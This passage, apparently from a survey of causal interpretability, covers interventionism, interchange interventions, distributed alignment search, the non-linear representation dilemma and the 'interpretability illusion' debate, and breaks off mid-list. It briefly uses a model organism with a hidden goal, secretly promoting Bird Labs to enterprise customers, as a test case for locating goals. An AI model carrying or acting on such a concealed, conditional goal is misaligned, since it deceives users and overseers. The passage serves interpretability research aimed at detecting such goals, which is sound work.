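A more basic objection is that nobody can intervene on a goal at all. It derives from the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's causal exclusion argument, which Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024), in *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, count among the most prominent objections to the idea that mental states cause anything. Kim starts from the view that mental states are distinct from physical states but can't change unless physical states change too. If the physical states are already enough to produce a person's behaviour, the mental states seem to play no part in causing it.

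Applied to a network, and put in terms of Woodward's conditions, the argument goes as follows.

1. The goal G cannot change unless some activations change.
2. Any manipulation of G therefore changes those activations as well.
3. The activations cause the behaviour Y.
4. The manipulation therefore changes causes of Y other than G, which the conditions forbid.
5. So no intervention on G is possible, and G is not a cause of Y.

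The philosophers Baumgartner and Gebharter call such a manipulation fat-handed because it cannot affect the whole without also affecting the parts.

Woodward (2011) replies in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion* that the standard exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what an experimenter should control for. In *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems*, Woodward (2022) adds that an intervention on a whole changes its parts in a way that fits the change in the whole, and that the parts are not a confounder. For example, when heating a gas raises its pressure, an experimenter doesn't have to rule out the faster motion of the molecules as an alternative explanation to the rise in temperature.

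By his test, two variables count as separate causes if interventions could, in principle, set each to any of its values regardless of the other's value. "Saying hello" and "saying hello loudly" fail because nobody can say hello loudly without saying hello. A goal and the complete set of activations that make it up fail for the same reason, so it makes no sense to require that one stay fixed while the other changes. The membrane voltage and the channel currents pass because experimenters can set each while holding the other fixed.

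Gebharter has argued that the theory of causal Bayesian networks, the graphs of causes and probabilities on which interventionism relies, supports Kim's conclusion. *Anti-reductionist Interventionism* (2023) treats this as an apparently serious challenge to Woodward's side. But if the exclusion argument succeeds, it also implies that temperature doesn't cause pressure, so it gives no special reason to distrust experiments on goals.

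Woodward's reply fits ordinary scientific practice, but it excuses only changes to the activations that make up the goal, not changes to other activations that the edit also alters and that affect the behaviour in their own right. Suppose that the directions for a goal and for a formal tone have a cosine of 0.3. A push of 10 along the goal direction then moves the reading for tone by 3. If tone affects the answer, part of the change in the answer is due to tone, which is an ordinary confounder, like the placebo effect. To tell the excusable changes from the confounding ones, an editor has to know which activations make up the goal, and this is usually what the experiment was meant to find out.

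### Modularity, compensation and weight edits

Pearl's definition assumes that an experimenter can replace one equation and leave the others intact, a property Hausman and Woodward call modularity. Without modularity, setting X could also change how Y responds to X, and the experimenter could not then learn from the result how the undisturbed system works.

In *Modularity: It Can—and Generally Does—Fail*, the philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright objects that one physical structure often sustains several causal relations. One of her examples is a carburettor, in which the shape of a single chamber governs several relations between the flows of air and fuel. Reshaping the chamber to alter one relation alters the others too.

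Whether modularity holds in a network depends on what the researcher changes. It holds when the weights are fixed and the researcher overwrites an activation, because this changes one equation and no others. The weights are more like Cartwright's chamber. A transformer applies the same MLP weights at every token position and to every input, so editing them cannot change what the layer does at only one position or for only one input. Modularity is also uncertain for a coarser description in which a goal and some beliefs jointly produce an action. It would require being able to change the goal without changing how the agent perceives its surroundings or plans its route. This requirement is not met when the agent stops running to the wall because it can no longer make out walls.

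Self-repair, in which other components behave differently after an ablation, need not be a failure of modularity. Suppose component A writes a = 1, a backup B reads A and writes b = 1 − a, and the behaviour is y = a + b. Setting a to 0 changes b from 0 to 1 and leaves y at 1, but B still computes 1 − a.

| Intervention | a | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set a to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
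| Set a to 0 and hold b at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the ablation removes A's output, B responds by the rule it always follows. No mechanism has changed, so the compensation is an ordinary effect of the intervention, and modularity is intact. The simpler description "y equals A's output" fails because it leaves out B. Woodward's entry describes a biological parallel in which a backup set of genes becomes active only when the main set fails. A geneticist can reveal the backup by first fixing those genes as inactive and then varying the main ones.

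The table also shows why two researchers can disagree about A and both be right. A's total effect on the behaviour is zero, but its direct effect, with B held in place, is 1. The direct effect matters to someone who wants to know which components normally produce the behaviour, while someone who plans to deploy the edited network needs the total effect, because B will be free to respond once the network is deployed.

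Some weight edits amount to intervening on a variable. For example, projecting a direction out of a component's weights sets the component's output along that direction to zero on every input. Further training usually replaces the function that computes an activation X with a new one, X = F′(earlier activations), so X still depends on the input. It also does this in many places at once, so other causes of the behaviour change too. Training is an intervention on the weights, and it can show that the new weights cause the new behaviour, but not that they do so by changing the goal.

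Two edits to the two-coordinate network illustrate the difference. The first changes the weights that write u, so that u = −g. The second leaves u alone and changes the weights that read it, so that the output is −2u. Both networks now output −2g. If a researcher clamps u to its old value g, the first network returns to its old behaviour, because the edit worked through u. The clamp has no effect on the second network, because u still holds its old value there, and any other part of that network that reads u will continue to use the old value. Such a check would make a claim to have changed a goal by training much stronger, since it distinguishes a new value of the goal state from a new response to the old one.

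### Which goal, and at what grain

So far we have assumed, for convenience, that G has only two values. Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard question this kind of assumption in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*. Suppose a mouse in a maze heads for some cheese. Its goal might be to get that piece of cheese or any cheese, to eat now or keep for later, or to stop being hungry. In general, adding a proposition to a goal described by propositions p₁, …, pₙ gives a more detailed goal, and it is hard to tell which of the two a system is pursuing. For the coin-run agent, "reach the coin" and "reach the coin as long as it lies on the ground" call for the same behaviour on every level where the coin lies on the ground, so an edit that seems to install the first goal may have installed the second.

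Woodward's entry also notes that statisticians distrust causal claims when nobody has a clear idea how to change the supposed cause. There is no agreed way to turn a raven into a lizard, so it is unclear what "being a raven causes blackness" predicts. A claim about the genes and chemical pathways behind the pigment is better because it is clear what changing them would involve. Someone editing a network can likewise describe the state that changed, its old and new values, and the behaviour each value produces, rather than writing "we changed the goal".

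Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that internal states may be the wrong place to look for goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. To show this, they trained up to 1,000 simple linear networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks, then trained probes to identify each network's task from its raw weights. Both linear and nonlinear probes did no better than chance. They conclude that networks do not encode goals directly, though they grant that the type of probe may explain this result.

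This experiment is weak evidence against reading or editing goals. A network's weights determine what it computes, so if the tasks require different computations, the weights must contain the difference even when these probes can't extract it. The experiment also compares separately trained networks, whose weights may do the same job in different arrangements, while most detectors and edits work with the activations of one network or of closely related ones. Finally, sorting points into two classes barely counts as a goal, if it counts at all.

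Their point about the environment is harder to answer. A mouse may find cheese by searching for something yellow, with no internal state that stands for cheese. Whether "it wants cheese" is a fair description then depends partly on what is yellow around it. Editing the mouse's internal state can change its search for yellow things, but can't settle whether "it wants cheese" is the correct description. The same is true of describing the coin-run agent's goal as "the right-hand end" or "the coin" on its training levels.

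Woodward's idea of proportionality helps to choose among candidate descriptions of a goal. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, calls a description of a cause proportional if changes in the cause correspond to changes in the effect and the description contains no irrelevant detail. Suppose that after an edit the agent runs to coins and yellow balls but ignores red balls. "It seeks coins" is too narrow and "it seeks round objects" too broad, while "it seeks yellow objects" fits all three results. Researchers can test this by varying one feature at a time, so experiments can partly settle how specific the description should be.

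Proportionality does not settle the whole question. Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that the interventionist account either gives no reason to prefer general descriptions to detailed ones or recommends descriptions so general that they are nearly empty. For example, a goal variable with the two values "whatever makes the agent go right" and "anything else" would match going right perfectly but explain nothing. Woodward's later position in *Downward Causation and Levels* is more modest. If the details make no further difference to an effect once the general variable is fixed, researchers may use the general variable without loss, but it need not be better than a detailed account. This is enough for someone editing a network, who needs a variable that predicts the results of edits but does not need proof that it is the only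 right one. The nearly empty variable fails this standard because it does not specify how to make an edit or predict any other behaviour.

Woodward's other idea, causal specificity, distinguishes a switch from a control with many settings. *Causal specificity and the instructive–permissive distinction* (Calcott, 2017) uses it to clarify the difference between instructive and permissive causes in biology. A single protein can trigger the growth of a whole body part, but biologists call it permissive because its presence does not determine the details of what grows. One way to measure specificity is to set a state to each of its values equally often and calculate how much information the setting gives about the resulting behaviour. A state that can send an agent to any of four corners carries log₂ 4 = 2 bits. A state that only determines whether the agent runs right or stands still carries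 at most 1 bit, however many values it has.

Ablation can't show that a state encodes a goal, because removing a state that the agent needs for moving or seeing may also stop it from pursuing its goal. Much better evidence comes from setting the same state to several values and finding that the agent competently pursues a different outcome for each. Researchers can take those values from the network's own activity on other inputs, as in interchange tests. A state that passes is a good candidate for the goal variable. Failure is less conclusive, because a network trained towards only one outcome may never have learned states for others.

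Philosophers disagree about how much such experiments can establish. Millière argues that causal interventions on language models, combined with careful control over their training data, could constrain theories of how people acquire language. Grammar is easier to study this way than goals, though, because linguists already have detailed candidate rules to test. Rajcic and Søgaard hold that a measure of goal-directedness describes only how well a formal model fits a system, and they recommend watching agents in realistic simulations instead. They accept that such measures can be useful in practice when researchers state the assumptions behind them.

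In simulations, several goals can again fit the same behaviour. Interventions can separate some of those goals because they show what the network does when its internal state no longer matches its surroundings in the usual way. Researchers choose a goal variable partly according to what they want to predict, but whether the network behaves as predicted does not depend on them. Woodward makes the same point about temperature. People use it partly because they cannot track every molecule, but it is a fact about gases that most molecular detail makes no difference to the pressure.

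## Locating the goal variable by swapping internal states

Researchers have to find a goal state before they can set it to several values. Sharkey and colleagues describe two ways to search a network. Researchers can split it into parts and work out what each part does, or they can start from a role, such as "the agent's target", and look for the part that fills it. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the second approach "what-then-where", because researchers first guess what algorithm the network follows and then look for where its variables are. They test the guess by copying internal states from the network's run on one input into its run on another and checking whether the output changes as it would if the network followed that algorithm.

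### From an algorithm to a prediction

The guess is a high-level causal model, a short program that computes a few named variables one after another. Testing it takes six steps.

1. Write a high-level model that gives the right output for every input of the task.
2. Pick one of its variables, and pick a site in the network that might hold that variable.
3. Choose a base input and a source input.
4. Run the high-level model on the source input and note the variable's value. Then run the model on the base input with that value forced in. Its output is the prediction.
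5. Patch the network's state at the site from the source input into its run on the base input.
6. Compare the network's output with the prediction, and repeat with other pairs.

If the two always agree, the high-level model is a causal abstraction of the network. Let N be the network, H the high-level model, and τ a function that translates the network's states into values of the high-level variables. The condition is that, for every input x and intervention i,

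τ(N run on x with i) = H run on τ(x) with τ(i)

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the high-level model. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, consider a perfect match unlikely for networks that solve complex real-world tasks. Researchers therefore report a graded score, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

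IIA = swaps after which the network's output matches the prediction / all swaps tested

Unlike a probe's accuracy, this score depends on how the network uses the state. But a high score is evidence only for the high-level model that produced the predictions, and another model may score just as well.

### An invented agent on a line

Suppose an invented agent lives on a line of cells numbered 1 to 9. Its input gives its position p and its target t, and its output is the number of steps it will take, with negative numbers for steps to the left. The high-level model has a variable for position, a variable for target, and the rule

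action = target − position

To look for the target variable, we need pairs of inputs that differ in both position and target. If the positions were the same, copying only the target would lead to the same action as copying the whole state, so a successful swap would not show which one we had copied.

Suppose the base input has position 2 and target 5, so the agent moves 3 steps right, and the source input has position 7 and target 1, so it moves 6 steps left. If the copied state holds only the target, the output should be 1 − 2 = −1. If it holds only the position, the output should be 5 − 7 = −2. If it holds everything, the output should be −6, as on the source input, and if it holds nothing relevant, the output should stay at 3.

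Let the agent's network have two neurons that mix position and target:

h₁ = 0.6t + 0.8p

h₂ = 0.8t − 0.6p

output = −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂

The output equals t − p, so the network solves the task. The table shows the results for four pairs when an experimenter copies both neurons or only one. Outputs are rounded to the nearest whole number.

| Base (p, t) | Source (p, t) | Prediction for a target swap | No patch | Both copied | h₁ copied | h₂ copied |
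|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 5) | (7, 1) | −1 | 3 | −6 | 3 | −6 |
| (4, 2) | (5, 8) | 4 | −2 | 3 | −3 | 4 |
| (6, 9) | (1, 8) | 2 | 3 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| (8, 3) | (3, 4) | −4 | −5 | 1 | −4 | 0 |
| IIA | | | 0% | 0% | 25% | 25% |

The "no patch" column shows the baseline, the share of pairs on which the network matches the prediction without any swap. Each neuron beats this baseline on one pair, but only because of rounding. For example, copying h₂ works on the second pair because the two positions are only one cell apart, so the position information it also copies has little effect.

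A coarser measure of the output, such as whether the agent goes left or right, would have hidden the problem. By that measure, the unpatched network matches the prediction on two of the four pairs (50%), and the network with both neurons copied matches it on three (75%). A researcher might conclude from the 75% that the copied state holds mostly the target, when it holds the position just as much.

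An experiment on a real goal also needs source inputs on which the network pursues a different outcome. The original coin-run agent has no such inputs, because it runs right on every level. The organism that promotes Bird Labs only to enterprise customers would work better. An experimenter could copy a state from an enterprise prompt into a free-tier prompt that asks a different question. If the copied state holds only the goal, the model should answer the free-tier question and promote Bird Labs in its answer. If the state holds everything from the enterprise prompt, the model should answer the enterprise customer's question.

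### Distributed alignment search

The invented network does have a target variable, but neither neuron holds it alone. Earlier interchange tests tried out groups of neurons one after another, and such a search would miss it. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a subspace instead. It rotates the activations into new coordinates, swaps some of these coordinates between the source and base inputs, and rotates the result back. In the notation of Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, the swap replaces the base state h_b with

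h_b + PPᵀ(h_s − h_b)

where h_s is the source state and the columns of P are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the subspace. Pᵀ measures how far the two states differ along each of these vectors, and P turns the measurements back into a change of state. Everything outside the subspace keeps its base value.

For the agent on the line, one column is enough, d = (0.6, 0.8). In the first pair h_b = (4.6, 2.8) and h_s = (6.2, −3.4), so the difference is (1.6, −6.2). It extends −4 along d, which is the difference between the targets, 1 − 5. The new state is

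(4.6, 2.8) − 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.2, −0.4)

and the output is −1, as predicted. The same direction gives the right output on the other three pairs, so its IIA is 100%.

In a real network nobody knows d in advance. DAS finds the subspace by gradient descent, with the loss

L = −Σ log p(y\* | base input, state swapped along P)

Here y\* is the output that the high-level model predicts for the swap, p is the probability that the patched network assigns to y\*, and the sum runs over the training pairs. The search changes only the rotation and keeps the network's weights and the high-level model fixed.

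DAS does not choose the size of the subspace. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) trains a separate rotation for each of several sizes and keeps the best one. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns the size along with the rotation, by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much of it to swap. Some coordinates may belong to no variable, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) sets aside a subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour.

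A rotation of a 768-dimensional state has 294,528 adjustable numbers, so DAS may fit its training pairs without finding anything general. Researchers therefore compute IIA on held-out pairs. A high score there shows that the subspace works for new combinations of base and source, but not necessarily for inputs of a new kind. For example, if every training and test pair for the line agent had targets between 1 and 6, the score wouldn't measure what a swap does when the target is 9.

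### What the search finds in trained networks

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a small network that receives two pairs of objects and reports whether the objects match in both pairs or in neither. They compared three high-level models. The first computes whether each pair matches and then compares the results. The second has a variable only for whether the first pair matches. The third stores only the identity of the first object and computes everything else in the last step. All three solve the task perfectly, so the network's accuracy is not evidence for one over the others.

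Guessing gives an IIA of 0.5. For the model with both equalities, DAS reached 1.00 in the network's first layer, while the best group of neurons found by brute-force search reached 0.60. In the third layer, DAS fell to about 0.5. For the model that stores the first object, DAS stayed close to 0.5 in every layer. These scores are the best of three runs on the training pairs, but a later replication on held-out pairs found the same decline across layers.

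In their other experiment, BERT predicted whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word. For instance, "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" implies the same sentence with "car", because a taxi is a car. A 256-dimensional subspace in layer 9 reached an IIA of 1.00 for the variable "the first word implies the second". Geiger and colleagues then searched this subspace for a simpler variable and found a part that stored the identity of a word, with an IIA of up to 0.98. The subspace apparently stored the identities of the two words, and later layers computed how they were related. The same check on the equality network scored only about 0.5, so that network did seem to store the equality itself.

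A subspace that appears to encode an agent's target could instead hold only the information from which later layers compute the target. Swapping would still succeed, because later layers would compute the source input's target from the copied information. Someone who wants to write in a target that no source input supplies would need to know whether the subspace holds the target itself or the information used to compute it.

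### When the map can be anything

DAS assumes that a rotation is enough to separate the variables. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. The map from activations to new coordinates could be any reversible function, which would also reach variables that a network encodes in a more complicated way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with this much freedom the test no longer distinguishes between algorithms. Their theorem rests on five assumptions:

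- The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
- Different inputs produce different states at every layer, so the network never loses information about its input.
- At every layer, each possible output has some state that produces it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to place the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
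- The network solves the task.

Under these assumptions, every algorithm that solves the task is a causal abstraction of the network, for swaps whose values come from actual inputs.

The proof constructs a map that works like an enormous lookup table. Each network state comes from only one input, so the map can look up the value that every variable in the algorithm would have on that input. The map also records the input in every one of its new coordinates. After a swap, the coordinates come from different inputs, and each one still records its source. The map then sends this mixture back to some network state that happens to produce the output the algorithm calls for, so the map carries out the algorithm and the network only produces the final output.

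This matters for any claim to have found a goal. On some levels, "head for the coin" and "head for the right-hand end" call for exactly the same actions. If the assumptions hold, an unrestricted map could fit either algorithm to the coin-run agent on those levels with perfect accuracy, even for swaps where the two algorithms predict different actions.

Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting. Their theorem proves only that such a map exists, so to test whether one can be learned in practice, they trained reversible neural networks as maps and scored them on held-out pairs. On the equality task, non-linear maps reached nearly perfect IIA in all three layers of the trained network, without the decline seen with DAS. They also reached over 80% on untrained networks with random weights.

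The results for language models were more extreme. Given "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", a model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the repeated name is first or second in the pair. Sutter and colleagues tested this algorithm on four Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Only the two larger models learned the task during training, yet non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on randomly initialized models of all four sizes. The theorem doesn't cover the randomly initialized models because they don't solve the task. Their scores are therefore separate evidence that a flexible map can itself supply the algorithm.

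In another experiment, Sutter and colleagues knew which algorithm was correct. The task was to compute "(A and B) or (B and C)", where A, B and C each state that two objects match. A network can compute the two "and" parts and combine them, or it can compute B and "A or C" and combine those. They trained one network to store the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another to store the second algorithm's variables there. In that layer, linear maps gave each network a perfect score for its own algorithm and about 0.75 and 0.65 for the wrong one. Non-linear maps gave both networks perfect or nearly perfect scores for both algorithms. However, the training had placed the variables in separate groups of neurons, which made them easy for a linear map to find. Linear maps may do worse on variables that a network has learned to encode without such training.

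### Restricting the map or charging for its complexity

Sutter and colleagues call the resulting choice the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only simple maps may miss variables the network uses, but allowing complex maps may turn up variables it doesn't use. They see two ways to proceed, each depending on an assumption about how networks encode information.

The simpler remedy is to allow only linear maps, as DAS does. This assumes that each variable has its own linear subspace. The assumption fails in the earlier network with a random sign a, a second number b = a·g, and output 2ab, if later layers also need a for something else, such as the direction the agent is facing. If the base state is (1, 1), with goal +1, and the source state is (−1, 1), with goal −1, then swapping only the goal should give (1, −1), which differs from the base state only in b. But the source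 state differs from the base state only in a, so no linear swap between them can change b without also changing a. The non-linear map (a, b) → (a, ab) gives g its own coordinate, and swapping that coordinate works every time. Someone who searched only with rotations would wrongly conclude that this network has no separate goal variable.

The alternative is to try maps of increasing complexity and weigh each gain in accuracy against the added complexity. This assumes that networks encode the variables they use in a fairly simple way, and that the chosen measure of complexity reflects what is simple for a network. The results on the largest Pythia model fit this idea. An eight-layer map scored almost perfectly throughout training and even before it began. Maps with one or two layers reached a perfect score only as training advanced, and the score of a linear map followed the model's own performance,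 which began to improve around step 3,000. But the theory doesn't determine how large a gain in accuracy justifies another layer. Sutter and colleagues find the linear result suggestive but say they can't justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so they too may have learned part of the task.

Choosing held-out pairs more strictly helps with either remedy. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but reused names from training. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names in the test set, the non-linear map failed on the random 410-million-weight model but scored perfectly on the trained one. The linear map also did reasonably well on the trained model. A comparable test for a goal variable would hold out whole targets or environments. The theorem does not cover such cases, because its lookup table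 needs an entry for every input.

Another control, useful even for linear maps, is to run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. When Geiger and colleagues did this on the equality task, DAS stayed at chance in small networks. Its accuracy rose once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, presumably because a large random state has more directions to choose from. Like Hewitt and Liang's random tags for probes, this control measures how much of a score the search can produce by itself. A search that passes these controls can still go wrong, because the learned subspace can affect the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use, or change the output more than copying the whole state does, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found.

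### Whether location guides editing

Even a correct location may not be the best place to make an edit. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase and colleagues tested this for facts stored in language models. They used causal tracing, which adds noise to the words that name a fact's subject so that the model loses the answer, then restores the original state at one place at a time and measures how much of the answer returns. Earlier work had used this method to choose which layer's MLP weights to rewrite. When Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers, the tracing results gave almost no indication of which layer would be best to edit. The layer alone predicted an edit's success far better. Tracing was related to success in one variant of the editing task, but even there it added little to the prediction. Tracing measures what an activation contributes to the existing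 computation, whereas an edit to the weights can succeed wherever it can outweigh the old answer. The study doesn't show that location is irrelevant to changing a goal, because it tested only one way of locating facts and didn't search for the subspace that holds a goal. It also judged edits by the model's answers, which can change even if the old goal state stays in place.

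## When a successful patch points to the wrong variable

Hase and colleagues found that editing a fact can succeed in a layer where tracing does not locate it. A successful patch can be misleading in the same way. Patching along a learned direction may change the output exactly as predicted, even on held-out pairs, by activating a pathway that the network never uses on real inputs. Someone who mistakes that direction for the goal variable will then edit the wrong variable.

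### A part that does more than the whole

Suppose the state at some site has two coordinates. The first tracks a feature, with values −1 and 1, but doesn't affect anything later in the network. The second is 0 on every real input, but each unit of change in it would change the output by 1. The base state is (−1, 0) and the source state is (1, 0), so they differ by (2, 0).

Suppose an experimenter patches along the diagonal d = (1, 1)/√2. The difference has a component of √2 along d, so the patch adds √2·d = (1, 1) to the base state.

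| What the experimenter copies | New state | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The first coordinate | (1, 0) | 0 |
| The second coordinate | (−1, 0) | 0 |
| The component along (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| The component along (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | −1 |

The two diagonal patches together make up the whole-state copy, and their effects of 1 and −1 add up to its effect of 0. Copying either coordinate alone has no effect. The diagonal patch works because the first coordinate determines how far the state moves, and the direction turns half of that movement into a change in the second coordinate.

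Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call a direction like the first coordinate causally disconnected and one like the second dormant. They describe the result as an interpretability illusion because the patch appears to show where the network stores the feature, but it only opens a new route to the output.

### The illusion in a language model

Their main example uses GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model, on the same kind of sentence as the one about Juana, Kristi and the mango, where the right answer is the name that isn't repeated. Earlier work had traced how the model finds that name. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in later layers use the signal to pick the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups but contributes little.

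Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for this signal inside the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They then patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names. They measured the fall in the logit difference, the model's score for the correct name minus its score for the repeated one. A fall of 100% means that the two names score equally on average, and a negative fall means that the correct name's lead has grown.

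They also split each direction into a part that later computations read and a part that doesn't affect them. For the MLP, the split is exact. Its output matrix turns 3,072 numbers into 768, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. For the residual stream, they counted a part as read if the three main name-picking heads use it to compute where they attend.

| What they patched | Fall in logit difference | Answers changed |
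|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Read part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Unread part of that direction | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Read part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Unread part of that direction | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Patching along the learned direction in the MLP nearly halved the logit difference, although copying the whole state slightly increased it. Removing the direction's unread part eliminated most of the effect, as it would in the two-coordinate example. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect without its unread part, and the researchers consider it a faithful representation of the signal.

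Overfitting does not explain the MLP result, because the test sentences used different names, objects, places and templates from the training sentences. The most telling control replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices. There was still a direction with an even stronger effect, so a successful patch at this site does not require anything the MLP has learned.

They expect the same problem in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. The feature passes through the MLP's input, so the hidden activations will vary with it, largely in dimensions that the output matrix ignores. The output matrix can also write in nearly any direction, including the one that the later component reads. The illusion requires these two conditions. The argument is plausible, but they demonstrated the illusion on only two tasks.

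The other task, recalling facts, helps explain the result of Hase and colleagues. A common way to edit a fact adds a matrix abᵀ to an MLP's output weights, which adds (b·x)a to the output for an activation x. An intervention along a single direction has nearly the same form. In layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found interventions of this kind that closely matched the edits. When they removed the unread part of the direction, the new fact gained almost no probability. An edit can therefore change the model as intended in a layer that never stored the fact, so its success does not show where the fact was stored.

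### Whether "illusion" is the right word

*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, January 2024) rejected both the label "illusion" and the test behind it. It used a three-coordinate network from Makelov et al.'s paper, which turns an input x into the state (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, so its output equals x. The third coordinate carries the signal, yet patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 has the same effect as patching the third coordinate. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, both patches produce an output of 5.

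Wu and colleagues applied the read-part test to the third coordinate. Its read part is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives only 1.8, so the test rejects a direction it should accept. This result depends on leaving the read part at its reduced length, whereas the original experiments rescaled it to length 1. In their reply, Wu and colleagues claim that rescaling makes the failure worse, but the rescaled patch gives 5, so the third coordinate passes. The illusory direction then passes too, because the network has one output and reads only one direction, so after rescaling every direction has the same read part, apart from its sign. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps 40% of its effect and the genuine one keeps 20%. The test is therefore useless in this network with or without rescaling, though it may still be informative for an MLP with 768 outputs.

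The reply also questions the evidence from GPT-2. Patching the MLP direction changed at most 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets 91.6% right. Wu and colleagues regard this as a failure to find any structure, and they report interchange accuracies of about 85% in their own work on another model. The original paper had already defended its measure by arguing that several components share the signal, so one that shifts the log odds by half is important, and three such components would change the answer. But a researcher who judged the direction by interchange accuracy would not have been misled by it. Interchange accuracy is a less reliable check in the experiment on facts, where illusory patches did change the model's answers.

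The deeper disagreement is about what counts as part of the network's computation. Wu and colleagues point out that real activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, and that such variation doesn't mean anything is wrong with a representation. They would treat a well-supported case as evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues had conceded that one could describe the MLP as holding two subspaces whose opposite effects normally cancel, like the two diagonals in the example. They find this unlikely because almost every MLP between two communicating components would need such a pair, and because random weights produce one too. They also admit that there is no settled definition of the true explanation against which a result would count as an illusion.

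Atticus Geiger, who also co-wrote the reply, joined Makelov, Lange and colleagues on the conference version, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024). The paper keeps the word "illusion" but says the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Neither side disputes that copying part of the state can have an effect that copying all of it does not, but they still disagree about whether such an effect reveals anything about how the network normally works.

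### Why training favours inflated effects

Tanyel and Ayvaz approach the problem by asking how large an effect a part of the state can have. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base states, and let w be the gradient of the output, meaning how strongly the output responds to a small change in each coordinate. For a direction d of length 1, patching along d changes the output by approximately

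(w·d)(d·Δ)

Added up over a full set of perpendicular directions, these effects give w·Δ, which is approximately the effect of copying the whole state. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest of the state moves the output back. For a single pair, the largest effect that any one direction can have is

½(w·Δ + |w||Δ|)

and it belongs to the direction halfway between w and Δ. In the two-coordinate example, w = (0, 1) and Δ = (2, 0), so the whole state has an effect of 0 and the best direction has an effect of 1.

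Inflation can also occur at a site where copying the whole state changes the output. Suppose the two states differ by Δ = (1, 0) and the output weights are w = (1, 1). Copying the whole state changes the output by 1, and so does patching along (1, 0), the direction in which the variable changes. Patching along the direction halfway between Δ and w changes the output by 1.207, and patching perpendicular to that halfway direction changes it by −0.207. A researcher who picks the direction with the largest effect would therefore choose the halfway direction over the correct one.

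Cross-entropy, the usual loss for DAS, has much the same effect. It keeps falling as the probability of the predicted answer rises towards 1. Pushing the output further therefore lowers the loss even after the patch has matched the effect of the source input, so the search turns the direction away from the variable and towards the halfway point. If T is the change in log odds when the whole input is replaced, the squared error (effect − T)² is instead smallest when the patch has an effect of exactly T.

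Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion weights. They first patched the last state before the output, where copying the whole state has an effect of exactly T. Directions trained with cross-entropy had effects larger than T in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task, and the median effect was between 1.64T and 3.00T, depending on the model. When they started from the same directions but used squared error, the effect differed from T by a median of 3.0%. They changed only the objective, so this is strong evidence that the objective caused most of the excess. Testing on new pairs does not remove the excess, because every pair shares the same push.

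They then mapped 18,221 sites inside six smaller models. At 16,489 of them, copying the cross-entropy direction had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole state. At 4,300 sites, copying the cross-entropy direction had a significant positive effect, but copying the whole state did not, even in combination with another part of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 0.04T.

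Inside the network, a squared error also needs the right target, because a single site normally produces only part of T. When the target was T, the squared error overshot the site's whole-state effect by a median of 0.09T, little better than the 0.11T of cross-entropy. It came close to the whole-state effect when that effect was the target. The difference between class averages, which involves no training on the output, also came close on the tasks where the researchers could test it.

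Much of the excess inside the network depends on attention. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a review containing the words "I cherished it". Copying the whole state at the verb in layer 10 had an effect of 0.09T, while the learned direction had an effect of 0.86T. Holding all later attention weights at their values from the base run reduced the learned direction's effect to 0.09T, so the patch had apparently worked by making later positions attend more to the verb. Across all the mapped sites, freezing attention this way removed 58% of the excess but left 90% of the whole-state effect.

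### Comparing a learned effect with the whole state

Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend that anyone who reports a learned effect take three steps:

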